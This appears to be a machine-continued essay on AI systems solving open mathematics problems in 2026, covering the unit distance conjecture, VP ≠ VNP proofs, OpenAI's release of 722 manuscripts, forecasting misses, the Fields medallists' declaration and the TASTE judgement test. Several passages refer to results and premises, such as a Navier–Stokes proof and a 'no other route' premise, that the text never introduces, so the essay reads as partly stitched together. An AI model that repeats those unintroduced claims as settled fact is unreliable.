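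In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two unit equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Erdős found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He proposed an upper limit of n<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

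In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with about n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026) adds that the mathematician Will Sawin showed δ can be 0.014. The number of pairs per point then grows like n<sup>0.014</sup>, so it doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Even this slow growth is enough to refute the conjecture.

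Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto, called it the first result AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself", and not just as a sign of things to come (Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026)).

The second example concerns square tables of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, there is one product for every way of choosing one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

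The conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this conjecture on 23 November 2026, both with Lean versions.

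One suitable family of arrangements is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture, but a proof of VP ≠ VNP has to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers noted in August that nearly all the most celebrated AI results were counterexamples, though he added that models could prove difficult statements too (The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*). The proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis have since made it much harder to argue that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

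### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported a solution or significant progress on roughly 9% of them. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, using on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

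The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 more (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). The three withdrawals don't show how many of the 722 manuscripts contain errors, because nobody could have read the whole collection in a day. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, with some serious errors among the unchecked ones.

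A 9% success rate can't be judged like an exam score, because people had left these problems unsolved. How impressive it is depends on the problems, since some open problems have defeated experts for decades and others have hardly attracted any attention. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and thought only seven were relevant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Testers need those failures to find out what the model can't do, even if a mathematician who only needs a theorem can ignore them.

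### The forecasts

Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years was far too optimistic. Recent forecasters have instead underestimated progress, as they did with the MATH benchmark.

The best-documented case is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which high-school students have nine hours to solve six problems. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress, gave more than 16%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran that year, specialists put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8.6% on average, and forecasters with outstanding records put it at 2.3%.

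In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve, but a forecast of 2.3% is hard to defend. The contest's president said he couldn't verify how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* points out that models often write many solutions and submit the best, which students can't do.

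The same article quotes Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal and was "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there. His warning was reasonable, but ten months later an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. A gifted eighteen-year-old must spend years learning what others have proved, whereas a language model has already read much of it. Measurement invariance can therefore also fail in a way that underrates the machine. An Olympiad medal may have been a better sign that research results were near for AI than it is for a student.

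Other expectations were just as wrong. A problem about colouring networks had been solved by August 2026, and Gowers said he hadn't necessarily expected to see that in his lifetime. The solution was one of ten results that together took only about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's own prices (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). In 2020 Hartnett thought it would probably take decades to put the contents of a research library into Lean. Six years later, Mehta reported in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that a start-up's agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages. That is one large book rather than a library, but the pace is clearly faster than Hartnett expected.

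Gowers's research group had tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, much as Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted chess programs to choose moves for the reasons people do. Language models then succeeded without the group's insights. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that the group had always known this might happen but was surprised by how quickly it did.

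### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026) posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies using them as a benchmark.

The medallists argue that mathematicians want to understand, and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for this. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. If a company produces a solution that no one can follow, the problem is no longer open and the ideas may never reach anyone. The medallists also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work.

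This test also relies on the "no other route" premise, but to support a different conclusion. Chess was supposed to show that the machine could think, whereas a solved problem was supposed to show that *mathematicians* had learned something. They might not learn anything from a proof, even if the machine understands it perfectly.

There is good evidence that it has sometimes failed. James Maynard, one of the signatories, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But NPR published this only two weeks after the proof appeared, and digesting a long proof can take years. Verifying a proof in Lean doesn't guarantee understanding either. A team once used Lean to verify a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze, another signatory, without fully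 understanding the proof, according to a presentation from Lean (2026).

The medallists' standard predates their loss to a machine. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

Gowers, a Fields medallist, gave the most careful reply. He agrees that people learn a lot from working on problems, even when they fail. But he thinks mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He belongs to the second group, for whom a solution is more than a proxy for understanding, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. His reply weakens the claim that mathematics has a single goal, but not the claim that solutions have become a less reliable sign of understanding.

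Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two blunter replies. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for publishing many papers. He finds it strange to blame machines for being efficient at what institutions chose to reward. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that if celebrated problems prove not to be especially hard for AI, this is a discovery, because people had believed they required exceptional human ingenuity.

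Nguyen is right, but we can't tell from a list of solved problems what the discovery is. Perhaps people had overlooked a fairly simple idea, or the machine combined more known results than anyone could hold in mind. Someone has to study the proofs to find out, and the medallists are afraid nobody will.

### Solving problems and choosing them

A mathematician also has to decide which problems are worth years of effort, and Lean can't check that decision. OpenAI's release doesn't test this ability well, because the model was given the problems. Several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the more obscure ones itself, but OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked.

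Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgement more directly in *TASTE* (August 2026), using AI safety research instead of mathematics. Models chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

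With 92 pairs, the standard error for guessing is about 5 points, so a score of 60% is only about two standard errors above chance, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky high score more likely. The gap between 60% and the human figure is more than three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance. A model that scores below 50% could be unlucky, or it could consistently prefer something the experts dislike.

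These results are good evidence that skill at solving problems doesn't automatically bring good judgement about research. They fit Epoch AI's finding that models have trouble picking out the important results in their own work. *TASTE* didn't cover mathematics, so the results don't show that models have bad taste in that field. The labels are opinions about proposals, not records of which ones succeeded, and people agree with them only about three-quarters of the time. A model that disagreed with the experts could be right, but finding out would require carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results. That could take years, whereas Lean's developers needed only a day to check the Riemann hypothesis.
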